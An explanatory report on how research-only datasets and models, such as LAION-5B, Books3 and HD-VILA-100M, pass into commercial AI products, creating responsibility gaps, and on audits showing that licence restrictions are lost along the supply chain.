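# Research-only releases and responsibility gaps in the AI supply chain

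## What a research-only release is and what a responsibility gap is

A research-only release is a dataset, an AI model or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) whose publisher limits it to research or non-commercial use, either through binding terms or through a statement alone. Universities, nonprofits and corporate research groups publish these releases so that other researchers can check their results and build on them. Companies and private individuals can often download the same files, and some turn them into products. If such a product injures someone, the result may be a responsibility gap, which is a harm that several parties contributed to but for which nobody can fairly, legally or practically hold any of them to account.

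### The chain from data to user

Few organisations now build an AI system from end to end. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises visits to the doctor. One organisation trains a large language model. The app's developer fine-tunes that model, which means training it further on smaller, more specialised datasets, in this case from two unrelated hospitals. The app therefore involves four organisations, not counting whoever supplied the original training text or the computers.

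A typical AI supply chain has five links. It starts with the people whose writing, photographs or medical records become source data, and who often don't know they are part of the chain. Dataset creators then collect, label and publish this material. University laboratories and nonprofits do much of this work, alongside commercial data suppliers. A developer, which may be a large company such as OpenAI or Google or an academic group working on a smaller scale, trains a model on the dataset. An application builder adapts the model to some purpose. The final link is the user, who may be a hospital with a legal department or an anonymous person running open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download and run without the developer's further involvement. The injured person may be none of these, such as a patient who didn't choose the app that left an allergy out of their summary.

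Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call one organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. An organisation can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another, and the chain contains loops, as when a company's users generate data that improves the model they are using. Starting from 36 model developers, the researchers ran automated searches, gathered more than 13,000 public documents and extracted links among about 9,700 organisations. Their account of the chain includes universities, national laboratories and independent institutes, which make their own models and datasets and often work with companies. Such a group is an intermediary when it stands between the original source of data or funding and the party that deploys a product.

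The map probably misses much of what passes through intermediaries, because it is based on news articles, press releases and company blogs, and a startup that downloads a university's dataset has no reason to announce it.

Research releases have been part of the AI supply chain from the beginning. According to Hopkins and colleagues, machine learning used to happen inside single organisations, until open datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, meant that researchers no longer had to collect their own. They regard the specialisation that followed as the sign of a healthy industry. That seems right, so a long supply chain is not in itself evidence that anyone in it is avoiding responsibility.

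### Five meanings of "research-only"

People use the label for arrangements with very different legal force, and publishers often combine several of them.

A non-commercial licence is formally the strictest kind of research-only release. The publisher permits copying on condition that the copier makes no commercial use of the material, and anyone who breaks the condition risks a claim for copyright infringement or breach of contract. But the rights holder has to bring that claim, and a university that has lost no sales has little reason to pay lawyers. A publisher also cannot license rights it does not hold. A laboratory that gathers photographs from the web does not own them, so it cannot license them. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects the parameters of a trained model at all.

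Under gated access, the publisher gives the files only to applicants who identify themselves and accept terms. The publisher then has a contract with a known person, which an open download usually does not provide. However, the contract generally does not bind anyone who gets a copy from that person, and one careless recipient can put the files into general circulation.

A disclaimer is a statement in a paper or a model card (the document that describes a model and its intended uses) that the work is for research and unsuitable for deployment. By itself it binds nobody, since no reader has agreed to anything. It can still matter as evidence, both in the publisher's favor, because it shows they warned people, and against them, because it shows they foresaw that people might deploy the work anyway.

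Sometimes "research" describes only who published a release, not how it may be used. A nonprofit must follow its own charter and the tax rules for charities, but those duties don't bind others who use what it publishes. It can release a dataset under a licence that allows any commercial use.

A legal exemption for research lifts a duty, whereas a licence imposes one. Some copyright statutes, for instance, let research organisations copy works for automated analysis on easier terms than companies get. The organisation that claims the exemption must meet its conditions. Whether the exemption also protects a company that later receives the dataset is a separate legal question.

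A licence and an access agreement bind the people who accept them, an exemption sets conditions for the body that relies on it, and a disclaimer or a nonprofit's good name puts no obligation on any user. As a rule, none of the five gives the patient with the missing allergy a claim against anyone. She is not a party to the licence, so she cannot enforce it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023), suggests that policymakers consider how developers release a system when deciding who should deal with its harms. This is sensible advice, provided they look at the actual arrangement rather than the label.

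### Many hands, and machines nobody controls

The idea of a responsibility gap has two roots, and they concern different problems.

The older one is about people. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. The first cause she named was the problem of many hands, in which so many people have contributed to an outcome that it may be impossible to say who is to blame. The standard illustration is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists what went wrong: software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability, and a weak response to the first accident reports. Each failure might have been harmless without the others, and the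 engineers who analysed the case found it hard to blame any single person.

Nissenbaum returned to the argument as a co-author of *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper on machine learning. In it, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out that developers now reuse whole models as they once reused pieces of code, so each contributor in the chain may be using something that many other people built. They think blame can still be traced, and that tracing such harms is a technical problem people can solve.

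Another of Nissenbaum's 1996 complaints was "ownership without liability", in which software companies claimed strong property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility for what the products did. A research-only licence is somewhat similar, because the publisher keeps the right to say who may use the work but disclaims responsibility for the consequences. The complaint applies less strongly to a laboratory that gives its work away, but it still applies.

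The second root is an argument about machines. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that responsibility requires control, and that the operating manual determines who has control of an ordinary machine. The manufacturer specifies what the device will do. An operator who uses it within that specification takes on responsibility for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the device departs from the specification. For example, someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if it explodes. This division fails for machines that learn in use, because their rules change after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The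 manufacturer could not have predicted it, and the building's owner did nothing wrong. Matthias concludes that in such cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. This concession matters because a developer who cannot predict what a model will do still fully controls whether to release it.

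Matthias's mechanism also fits research releases only loosely. A published model's parameters usually stay fixed until somebody retrains it, so the unpredictable changes come from other people further along the supply chain, which is again the problem of many hands. The point about the manual applies better. A model card marked "research only" gives a hospital no specification for clinical use, so responsibility never properly passes from maker to operator as it ordinarily would.

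### The accountability horizon

The problem of many hands is worse when organisations in a supply chain cannot all see one another. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term accountability horizon for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see along its own chain. An organisation generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps the parties they deal with, but little beyond that. This makes it harder to assess a system's risks, which requires knowing both how its makers built it and where people are using it. The developer lacks the second kind of knowledge and the deployer lacks the first, so in many cases nobody can assess the risks reliably.

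Problems can go unnoticed even when each component looks sound. Hopkins and colleagues describe a developer who fine-tunes a model on a second dataset without knowing that it shares a source with the model's original training data. The model may be overconfident about the overlapping material, and the developer has no reason to check for this. *Position is Power* (2025) applies the idea of the horizon to system prompts, the standing instructions that companies add to a language model. Each organisation in a chain can add a system prompt but can see only the one it added.

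Cobbe and colleagues write mostly about AI services, where the provider runs the model on its own computers and could at least monitor its customers. They suggest identity checks like those banks carry out. A university that posts files for open download has no customers to check, so its horizon can lie at the download.

Engineers also disregard problems they could see. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, in universities and on open-source projects. The interviewees readily agreed that AI could do harm, but almost always said that preventing it was the job of someone else in the chain. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose buyer turns the pipe into gun barrels. Another, who had built translation benchmarks from existing components, would not take full responsibility for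 the framework underneath them, and thought the client who deployed the service was finally responsible. Widder and Nafus took these remarks as "statements of fact, not attempts to be exculpatory".

They trace the attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that people can work on one without thinking about the inside of the others. Modularity is good engineering, but it also teaches people to treat whatever lies outside their module as someone else's business. The study is small and recruited partly through existing contacts. It shows how engineers reason, but cannot show how often an injured person goes without an answer. One detail is encouraging. An engineer whose company offered the same software both as an open release and as a download that required an email address preferred the second because "we know who they are", so even a small requirement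 can help developers see a little further down the supply chain.

### Shielding and drift

None of this involves bad faith. Critics who allege bad faith, or something close to it, use the term "data laundering" for passing data through a research body so that its commercial use looks legitimate. The writer and programmer Andy Baio made this charge early and plainly in *AI data laundering* (2022). He argued that companies leave the heavy work of collecting data and training models to non-commercial bodies, which lets the companies avoid accountability and possibly legal liability. Baio acknowledged that it was unclear in 2022 whether training a model on copyrighted works infringed copyright, but he thought infringement would be "a harder case to make" if the collecting and training had happened in a non-commercial setting. The company can then benefit from copying that would have looked worse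 if the company had done it itself.

This argument is strong for copyright, at least where the law treats non-commercial copying more leniently, but it is weaker for other harms. The patient with the missing allergy has no complaint about how anyone copied the training text, so the fact that a university did the copying helps an app developer much less in her case.

Baio's argument also conflates effect with purpose, since a research body can shield a company without either of them intending it. In Nissenbaum's original account, nobody steps forward to accept blame, sometimes out of genuine puzzlement and sometimes out of deliberate avoidance. Avoidance does occur in commercial chains. Cobbe and colleagues describe AI providers that disclaim liability in their standard contracts and move data work to countries with weaker privacy and labour laws. Showing deliberate avoidance in a research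 release would require evidence that the company paid for the work, directed it, lent staff to it or had an understanding about using the result. A gap can also arise unintentionally, as when a doctoral student posts a dataset to accompany a conference paper, another group trains a model on it, and three years later a company that has never heard of the student sells a product built on the model. Many cases will fall in between, where a company had no part in the release but chose it because it was free and offered some legal reassurance.

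The distinction matters for designing a remedy, though not to the injured person. If a company arranged for an intermediary to shield it from responsibility, a court or legislature can disregard the intermediary and treat the company as though it had done the work itself. If the material spread without such an arrangement, that rule doesn't apply, and measures such as records of where data came from and who took it are more useful. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed came to believe that responsibility lay elsewhere without anyone planning it, so it is better to assume there was no arrangement until someone produces a funding agreement that shows one.

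### Four questions for any case

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person helped to cause it, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. Those conditions yield three practical questions about any harm: who caused it, who could foresee it, and who could have prevented it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar list for regulation, dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. A fourth question, who can pay, comes from Cooper and colleagues' distinction between being accountable, which means stepping forward to answer for the harm, and being liable, which means compensating the victim.

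Suppose the language model inside the medical app came from a university that had released it for research only. An expert may be unable to say whether the omission began with the university's training data or the hospitals' records, because, as Hopkins and colleagues put it, a fine-tuned model is like a blended soup whose separate ingredients nobody can easily recover. The university's restriction shows that it foresaw misuse in general, but it knew nothing of this clinic, while the app's developer knew exactly where the summaries would go. The university could have prevented the harm before release, the developer through testing, and the doctor by checking the summary against her own notes.

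The party able to pay damages may not be the one best placed to prevent the harm. A startup can be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets or too little insurance to pay the damages it owes, and an anonymous user cannot be reached. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, which applies whether or not a party was careless, for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. In this example that is probably the startup, which may be insolvent by the time the patient sues.

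## How research datasets end up in commercial models

Real supply chains are harder to follow than the medical app's, because the people in them seldom record their reasons. In four unusually well-documented cases, researchers or volunteers collected other people's pictures, books or videos and published the collection, and companies trained models on it. The collectors differed in who paid them, what they published and on what terms, so they also differed in how much they could have controlled.

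### Common Crawl

Two of the four chains start with Common Crawl, and a third drew on it. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has copied large parts of the public web since 2008 and lets anyone download the copies. It publishes a new snapshot about once a month, and *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) puts a recent one at around three billion pages.

A site owner can use robots.txt, a small text file, to tell crawlers by name whether they may visit, but compliance is voluntary. If a newspaper bars OpenAI's crawler but overlooks Common Crawl's, its articles still enter Common Crawl's archive, and OpenAI can download them from there. Barring Common Crawl later stops new copies but leaves the old snapshots available. A company can therefore train on pages whose owner barred its crawler and still truthfully say that the crawler obeyed robots.txt.

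Common Crawl is about a decade older than the language-model industry, and people who study language or the web also use it. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, paid most of its bills for years, though OpenAI and Anthropic have donated more recently. It would be a stretch to call it a front for AI companies. Still, it could stop crawling sites that refuse any AI company's crawler, and it could delete a site's pages from old snapshots on request. Either step would make those pages unavailable to linguists as well as to OpenAI.

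### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion

LAION (Large-scale AI Open Network) is a German nonprofit that organised its early work on a public chat server. Christoph Schuhmann, who led the project, is a high school physics and computer science teacher from the Hamburg area, according to Bloomberg's *A High School Teacher’s Free Image Database Powers AI Unicorns* (2023). LAION's volunteers wanted to reproduce CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. OpenAI had published the model but not the 400 million captioned pictures used to train it, and Google had not released its own collection of 6.6 billion.

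LAION's volunteers searched the code of web pages collected by Common Crawl for image links with alt-text, the short description that screen readers speak aloud to blind users. About 300 cheap cloud machines then downloaded the images from the original sites. The volunteers used OpenAI's CLIP model to convert each image and caption into lists of numbers, then computed the cosine similarity between them, which is higher when the caption matches the image better. They dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion. LAION therefore relied on a company's model to build a dataset that companies later used.

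LAION published the links, captions and scores but none of the images. In *Questions, answered*, it calls its datasets "simply indexes to the internet". It had given a more explicit reason in 2021 for a smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, when it reserved a ten-terabyte version with the images for internal use and told everyone else to download them again "due to licensing issues". Leaving out the images matters more in law than in practice, because LAION also supplied a free tool for downloading them, and the datasheet in the *Appendix (LAION-5B)* estimates that ten machines could fetch the whole collection in a week.

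The volunteers needed computers. Emad Mostaque, who was planning a generative AI business and wanted to train on LAION's data, offered some. In a Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News, Schuhmann says the team was "very skeptical" until it got cloud processors that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000. Mostaque's company, Stability AI, became a named sponsor of LAION-5B, along with the model-hosting company Hugging Face. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the dataset's announcement, lists a third sponsor, Doodlebot, and specifies that the support was computing resources. One version of the paper by Schuhmann and colleagues lists two of its authors, Richard Vencu and Katherine Crowson, under both Stability AI and LAION. Vencu had designed the system that gathered the data.

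Stable Diffusion, the image generator that made Stability AI famous, came out of a second academic group. CompVis, a computer vision laboratory at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, had developed the method, latent diffusion, with a researcher at Runway, which makes video-editing software. Robin Rombach of the Munich group and Patrick Esser of Runway led the work on Stable Diffusion. Stability AI supplied the computing power, and Rombach later joined the company. They trained the model on three parts of LAION-5B: the English pairs, a high-resolution subset, and a subset of pictures that LAION predicted people would find attractive. A year after its launch, Stability AI was seeking a valuation of $4 billion.

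Most signs of a deliberate arrangement are present. Stability AI sponsored LAION and shared staff with it, and Mostaque had made his intentions clear. But there is no sign that the company directed the work. LAION gave the data to everyone, and Google, which was not a sponsor, trained its Imagen generator partly on LAION-400M. Schuhmann says he has made no money from LAION and has turned down job offers to stay independent. LAION was most likely a real research project that a company supported because it wanted the output. Any legal protection the company gained was probably worth far more than $10,000 of computing, whether or not anyone thought of it that way.

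Stability AI broke none of LAION's terms, because LAION paired a research-only disclaimer with a licence that allowed almost any use. Schuhmann and colleagues "strongly advocate" academic use only, and the datasheet warns that nobody should put a model trained on the uncurated data into production under any circumstances, because doing so is "neither safe nor responsible". But the same datasheet gives the licence as CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use as long as the user credits the source. Beaumont remarks that it "poses no particular restriction". A Hugging Face user, adamhrv, complained in *Suggestion* that the licence label was misleading, since it covered a text file of links while everyone talked about the dataset as if it were the images.

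The datasheet's account of consent is weak. According to the datasheet, site owners consent to crawling because Common Crawl respects robots.txt, though it acknowledges that the people in the photographs may never have agreed to the upload. Failing to object to a crawler is minimal consent, and the person who edits robots.txt is often not the photographer. The University of Washington's research ethics office told the team that the project needed no review because the data were public and the researchers did not intervene with the people depicted. That may correctly reflect the rules on human subjects, but those rules weren't written to address what a company might later build with the data.

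LAION could not license the photographs, but it owned the list and could have put a non-commercial licence on it or asked people to identify themselves before downloading it. LAION now requires users of a cleaned successor dataset to share their contact information, so the second measure was feasible. It could also have removed the images that its classifier flagged as unsafe, about 3% of the total. Instead, it tagged them and left them in for researchers to study. That decision looked much worse after investigators found images of child sexual abuse in the collection. Stability AI had the same tags and made the final decision about what to train on.

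### Books3 and The Pile

In October 2020 an independent developer, Shawn Presser, posted Books3, a dataset containing the plain text of 196,640 books taken from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site for pirated e-books. Presser wanted people outside the large companies to have training data as good as OpenAI's. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 partly on two collections of books whose contents it did not disclose.

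Two months later EleutherAI, then an informal group of volunteers with no corporate owner, included Books3 in The Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, including Common Crawl. Books3 made up roughly an eighth of The Pile's 825 gibibytes. The Eye, a volunteer-run web archive, hosted the files, and Beaumont thanks the same archive for hosting a copy of LAION-5B. Hardly any money changed hands at this stage, so it would be inaccurate to describe it as a company paying a research body to do its copying.

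EleutherAI's paper on The Pile named Bibliotik as the source of Books3. The separate copy of Books3 on Hugging Face carried an MIT licence, a software licence that lets anyone do nearly anything with the material, including sell it. The publishers were researchers, but the licence did not limit others to research use. Nobody involved in the release had the right to grant such permission for the 196,640 books. The choice of licence was probably habit, since programmers often put MIT licences on their code.

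EleutherAI trained its own open models, including GPT-J, on The Pile. Microsoft and Nvidia used Books3 in a joint model with 530 billion parameters, Bloomberg used it in a model for finance, and Meta used it in the first LLaMA models. Meta's paper on LLaMA accurately described Books3 as a section of The Pile, a publicly available dataset for training language models, but didn't mention Bibliotik. The text of the books was the same at every step, but EleutherAI had given them a paper, a name and a place in a standard collection that other researchers already used. An engineer who would never have asked a manager for permission to download books from a pirate site could cite The Pile without hesitation.

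In August 2023, The Eye took Books3 down after a complaint from the Danish Rights Alliance, an anti-piracy group that acts for publishers and authors. Hugging Face also disabled its copy. By then the collection had been public for almost three years. The takedown did not affect the models that companies had already trained, and several groups of authors sued over them.

EleutherAI's only effective control would have been to leave Books3 out. A stricter licence would have achieved little, because the group had no rights in the books to license, and an application form would only have slowed the spread of pirated copies. Leaving Books3 out would have made the dataset less useful for training models to follow long passages, since few other sources serve that purpose as well as books. In 2025, however, EleutherAI and its partners showed that an alternative was possible by releasing the Common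 Pile, a collection made entirely of public-domain and openly licensed text.

### HD-VILA-100M and its descendants

Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory in Beijing, was more careful with HD-VILA-100M, a video dataset it built at Microsoft's expense and offered for research. It published links to 3.3 million YouTube videos rather than the videos themselves, along with automatic transcripts of the speech and the start and end times that divide the videos into 103 million clips.

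Nobody can train a model on a list of links, so every user has to download the videos from YouTube again. Microsoft avoids distributing other people's films, and each user becomes responsible for their own copies and for complying with YouTube's terms, which forbid downloading without permission. One benefit is that a person who deletes a video from YouTube also removes it from every future download. The drawback for science is that links stop working over time, so two laboratories that start from the same list a year apart will train on different data. Microsoft cannot see who downloads the videos, because those requests go to YouTube.

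Other groups soon built on the list. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina et al., 2026) compares its video dataset with 19 earlier ones and records the source of each. Five of the 19 derive from Microsoft's dataset.

| Dataset | Built from | Clips | Hours of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD-VILA-100M | YouTube | 103 million | 371,500 |
| Panda-70M | HD-VILA-100M | 70.7 million | 167,000 |
| Koala-36M | HD-VILA-100M | 36 million | 172,000 |
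| VAST-27M | HD-VILA-100M | 27 million | 77,000 |
| VidGen | HD-VILA-100M | 1 million | 3,000 |
| OpenVid-1M | Panda-70M and others | 1 million | 2,100 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues report that Panda-70M has 3.8 million source videos, half a million more than the dataset it came from. Either one of the figures is wrong or the two teams counted differently. A person who wanted to know whether their own video was in Panda-70M would have to search its list of videos.

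HD-VILA-100M pairs its clips with the speech in them, which is often a poor guide to what is on the screen. The five datasets derived from it improved the text by using captions written by models. For Panda-70M, researchers at two universities and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, cut the videos into more coherent clips and had several captioning models describe them. A company that wants to generate video from written prompts needs descriptions of this kind, so each round of academic work also made the material more useful commercially.

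Meta trained its Make-A-Video generator partly on ten million clips from HD-VILA-100M, one of the examples behind Andy Baio's charge of data laundering. HPC-AI Tech, a startup, used that dataset's descendant, Panda-70M, for its Open-Sora video generator. The charge fits these datasets less well than it fits LAION-5B, because the groups that first released the data were themselves large companies with plenty of lawyers. They released it as research, and researchers at other companies then used it.

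OpenVid-1M, from Nanjing University, ByteDance and others, includes the video clips themselves, so deleting a video from YouTube no longer affects the dataset. Three groups of researchers now stand between the person who filmed a video and a company that trains on OpenVid-1M, and Microsoft's terms were attached to a dataset two steps earlier. A group called TempoFunk has also uploaded a 21.6-gigabyte copy of the original list to Hugging Face as *hdvila-100M*, under AGPL-3.0, a software licence that permits commercial use.

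Microsoft did not own the videos, so it could control only its list of them. It could have released the list only to named applicants and required anyone who built on it to pass on the same terms. Snap could have done the same with its later version, and it had the added advantage of owning the captions that made that version useful.

### LAION-BVD

LAION followed in August 2026 with a far larger video collection, the Big Video Dataset (LAION-BVD), built with the University of Tübingen, the Jülich Supercomputing Centre and others. The team again searched Common Crawl, this time for links to videos. Of the 4.7 billion candidates it found, it kept the 1.3 billion that pointed to YouTube, Vimeo or Dailymotion. Because these links appeared on other people's pages, such as a blog that links to a YouTube clip, a video site cannot stay off the list by barring Common Crawl from its own pages.

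The researchers then tried to download 130 million of the videos and succeeded with about 80 million, or 13.5 million hours. The largest earlier dataset in their comparison has 7.1 million videos. They used 2,000 virtual servers and, "to ensure robust access", a residential proxy network. Such a network sends each request through an ordinary household's internet connection, so one bulk downloader appears to the video site as thousands of home viewers. Video platforms commonly block or slow bulk downloads from data centres, and Hochlehnert and colleagues acknowledge that the platforms can restrict access. In its announcement, though, LAION asks users to respect "applicable laws and platform terms", which is awkward given how it collected the data.

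Public bodies paid for much of the work. The acknowledgements list the German research ministry, the German Research Foundation, several European Union programmes, time on public supercomputers and some philanthropic money. One author, Andrej Radonjic, is from Wynd Labs, the company that develops GRASS, a network that pays people for their spare home bandwidth and uses it to gather web data. The announcement thanks GRASS for access to its "data infrastructure", but the paper's acknowledgements do not mention it. GRASS is the obvious candidate for the proxy network used in the paper, but this is an inference because the paper does not name the network.

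GRASS also delivers the files. According to LAION's *Access BVD-RAW*, researchers who want the full videos first state their institution and purpose and accept the terms. Once LAION approves, they send GRASS a list of videos, and GRASS copies them to the researchers' own storage for a fee of up to $2.50 per terabyte. The sample request points to a GRASS storage address, which suggests that the company also holds the 80 million videos. LAION's terms bind the researchers who apply, but it matters at least as much what LAION's agreement with GRASS allows the company to do with its copy.

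The terms are much firmer than they were for LAION-5B. LAION releases the dataset "exclusively for research purposes and NOT for commercial use", and at least one part of it, the audio subset *BVD-A-1.7M*, carries CC BY-NC 4.0, the Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. That licence is broader than LAION's statement because it also lets hobbyists use the material for non-commercial purposes other than research. The licence covers only what LAION owns, such as captions, and grants no rights in the recordings.

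LAION justifies the project on the grounds that large video datasets, and the models trained on them, are concentrated in a few mostly American technology companies whose work outsiders cannot check or repeat. This is a serious argument, because a strict rule against collecting video without permission would leave the largest platforms with an advantage that nobody could examine. Google owns YouTube and does not need LAION's help, whereas a university group in Tübingen could not have assembled anything on this scale from the earlier public datasets. But the argument is stronger as a case for giving researchers the data than as a defense of using a proxy network to get it.

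Of the four groups of collectors, this one had the most control over what it released, because it handled the videos themselves and already knew how LAION-5B had turned out. It could have limited itself to videos whose uploaders had chosen a Creative Commons licence, though the dataset would have been much smaller. It could also have screened the material, but Hochlehnert and colleagues applied no safety filters of their own during collection, reasoning that the platforms already moderate what they host. That is a surprising amount of trust to place in moderators after the abuse images in LAION-5B. The application process for the raw videos is an improvement, since LAION learns who each recipient is. But LAION's *Dataset Versions* lists the 55 million captioned clips and 300 million video frames, with the media files included, as open downloads on Hugging Face, and a company that wants to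 train a model could start with those.

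## How licence restrictions disappear between dataset and application

LAION's non-commercial licence on its audio collection has little effect unless the people who build on the collection pass the restriction on. A model trained on the audio will have its own page and licence label, and an app that uses the model will have another label. People have to copy the restriction from one label to the next by hand, and audits show that they rarely do.

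### How a licence should carry forward

Someone who builds on a licensed work has to meet the licence's conditions and, under many licences, pass them on. If the owner grants no licence, other people may copy the work only where copyright law makes an exception.

A restriction can disappear in three ways. The dataset's publisher may declare no licence, which leaves model developers with nothing to pass on. A model developer may label the model with a new licence without regard to the dataset's terms, or an application developer may ignore the model's terms.

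The first two happened with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, popular model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that programs can search text by meaning. Its Hugging Face page gives its licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, found 1,656 applications using it on GitHub, the main site where programmers publish code. The model's publishers list 21 training datasets, of which nine declare no licence and three have share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts the material to release the result on the same terms. An application developer who sees only "Apache 2.0" learns none of this, and even reading all 21 dataset pages would not show what the owners of the nine datasets without a declared licence allow.

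### What happened in 232,270 chains

MiniLM is one example from a much larger audit. Jewitt and colleagues took the training datasets that models list on Hugging Face, searched GitHub for code that loads those models, and scanned each application's files for a licence. They counted every combination of one dataset, one model and one application as a chain, and analysed 232,270 chains across 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. Popular models therefore carry a lot of weight. MiniLM, with 21 datasets and 1,656 applications, could alone account for up to 34,776 chains.

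In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the dataset, model and application had no declared licence. When the dataset had none, the model had a definite licence 88.8% of the time, which hid the gap. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a licence first appeared at the model. ImageNet's standard version reached 1,709 applications and The Pile reached 2,139, so clear terms on a few dozen famous datasets would help a great deal.

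A dataset with "no declared licence" in the audit may still have terms, because the audit counts vague labels such as "other" as unknown. ImageNet is one of the best-known research-only datasets, and its terms limit it to non-commercial research and education. Because those terms match no standard licence, the audit lists it as having no licence.

An earlier project, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), suggests that this is common. The team worked with lawyers to trace the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. Hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of them. That fell to 30% after the team searched the papers and code repositories, so most of the missing licences existed but had not reached the download page. Where Hugging Face did show a licence, 66% of the labels fell into a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's creator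 had chosen, often making the data look less restricted than it was. The team called this a crisis of "license laundering", meaning the loss or replacement of licence obligations as other people reuse a dataset or model. Much of what they found looks like careless uploading, although "laundering" suggests intent.

Some relabelling is deliberate. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) criticises DataComp-LM, a project by researchers from more than 20 universities, companies and nonprofits. The researchers extracted text from Common Crawl's copies of the web and released it under CC BY 4.0, the licence LAION-5B also carried. Atkinson, a former lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit whose staff took part in the project, reads this as a declaration that the original writers had given up their rights. That reading is harsh, because a licence can only cover rights that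 the licensor holds. But a developer who sees "CC BY 4.0" will probably assume it covers the text, much as readers of Books3's MIT label did.

### How to read the survival figures

The researchers measured survival in the 87,639 chains where all three items had a licence they could classify.

| Licence category | What it asks of the next user | Survival from dataset to application |
|---|---|---|
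| Permissive (MIT, Apache 2.0) | Keep the licence text and copyright notice | 95.1% |
| Share-alike (CC BY-SA) | Release adaptations on the same terms | 4.7% |
| Copyleft (GPL) | Release the whole derived work on the same terms | Under 7% |
| Use-restricting (OpenRAIL, Llama) | Avoid certain uses and pass on the prohibition | Under 7% |
| Non-commercial or no-derivatives | Make no commercial use, or publish no adaptations | Under 7% |

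The survival rate is the share of chains in which the application at the end has the same type of restrictive licence as the dataset at the start. Of the 15,678 chains that began with a share-alike dataset, 739 ended in an application with a share-alike licence, a survival rate of 4.7%. If a dataset has two restrictive licences, the application must have both for the chain to count. Wikipedia's text has two, and 86 of its 4,849 chains ended in an application with both.

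The licence of the model between the dataset and the application doesn't affect the result. If the model's developer drops a share-alike licence and the application's developer happens to choose one for unrelated reasons, the restriction still counts as having survived. The rate at which people pass restrictions on is therefore probably even lower than the measured survival rate.

Coincidence also inflates the 95.1% figure for permissive licences. An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that about 91% of application licences were permissive. A programmer who had never heard of the dataset would therefore usually choose MIT or Apache anyway, and the chain would count as a success. The simplest explanation for all five rows of the table is that application developers choose a licence out of habit and rarely check the licences upstream.

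Most of the losses happen earlier, though, when someone trains a model. Of the chains with three known licences, 37.5% lost at least one category: 23.9% only between dataset and model, 5.5% only between model and application, and 8.1% at both steps. A company that checks only the licences of the models it uses will therefore miss most of these losses.

These figures track licence labels rather than legal rights, so a lost label does not always mean that someone has breached a licence. An application may fetch the model from Hugging Face instead of including a copy, and its developer can then put an MIT licence on their own code without claiming anything about the model. It is also unsettled whether a model is an adaptation of its training data. If it isn't, a share-alike dataset may place no condition on the model's licence.

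The rate of licence conflicts reported in the 2025 audit depends heavily on how a conflict is defined. The audit found conflicts in 35.5% of the links between models and applications under its researchers' own rules, but in only 3.2% of the same links under the European Commission's compatibility rules. Most of the difference comes from licences written specially for AI, which the Commission's rules don't cover. The researchers think their own figure is more accurate, and they are probably right that those licences require applications to pass the terms on. However, the 35.5% figure does not measure the share of applications that break the law.

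The audits' other serious limit is that they can trace licences only for models that list their training data, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face do. Developers who disclose their data may be more careful about licences than others, or their licence problems may simply be easier to find. For the owner of a dataset, an undisclosed use is worse than a mislabelled one, because no record links the dataset to the model.

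### Missing texts and lost names

Even permissive licences are seldom passed on in full with datasets and models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked datasets, models and applications labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD for the licence text and copyright notice that those licences require people to preserve. The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of applications.

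The design of the two websites probably explains much of this gap. Programmers on GitHub expect to find a file called LICENSE, while publishers on Hugging Face can set a label on the item's page without adding a file. Large organisations do no better than hobbyists. Of 462 items from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, seven had both documents.

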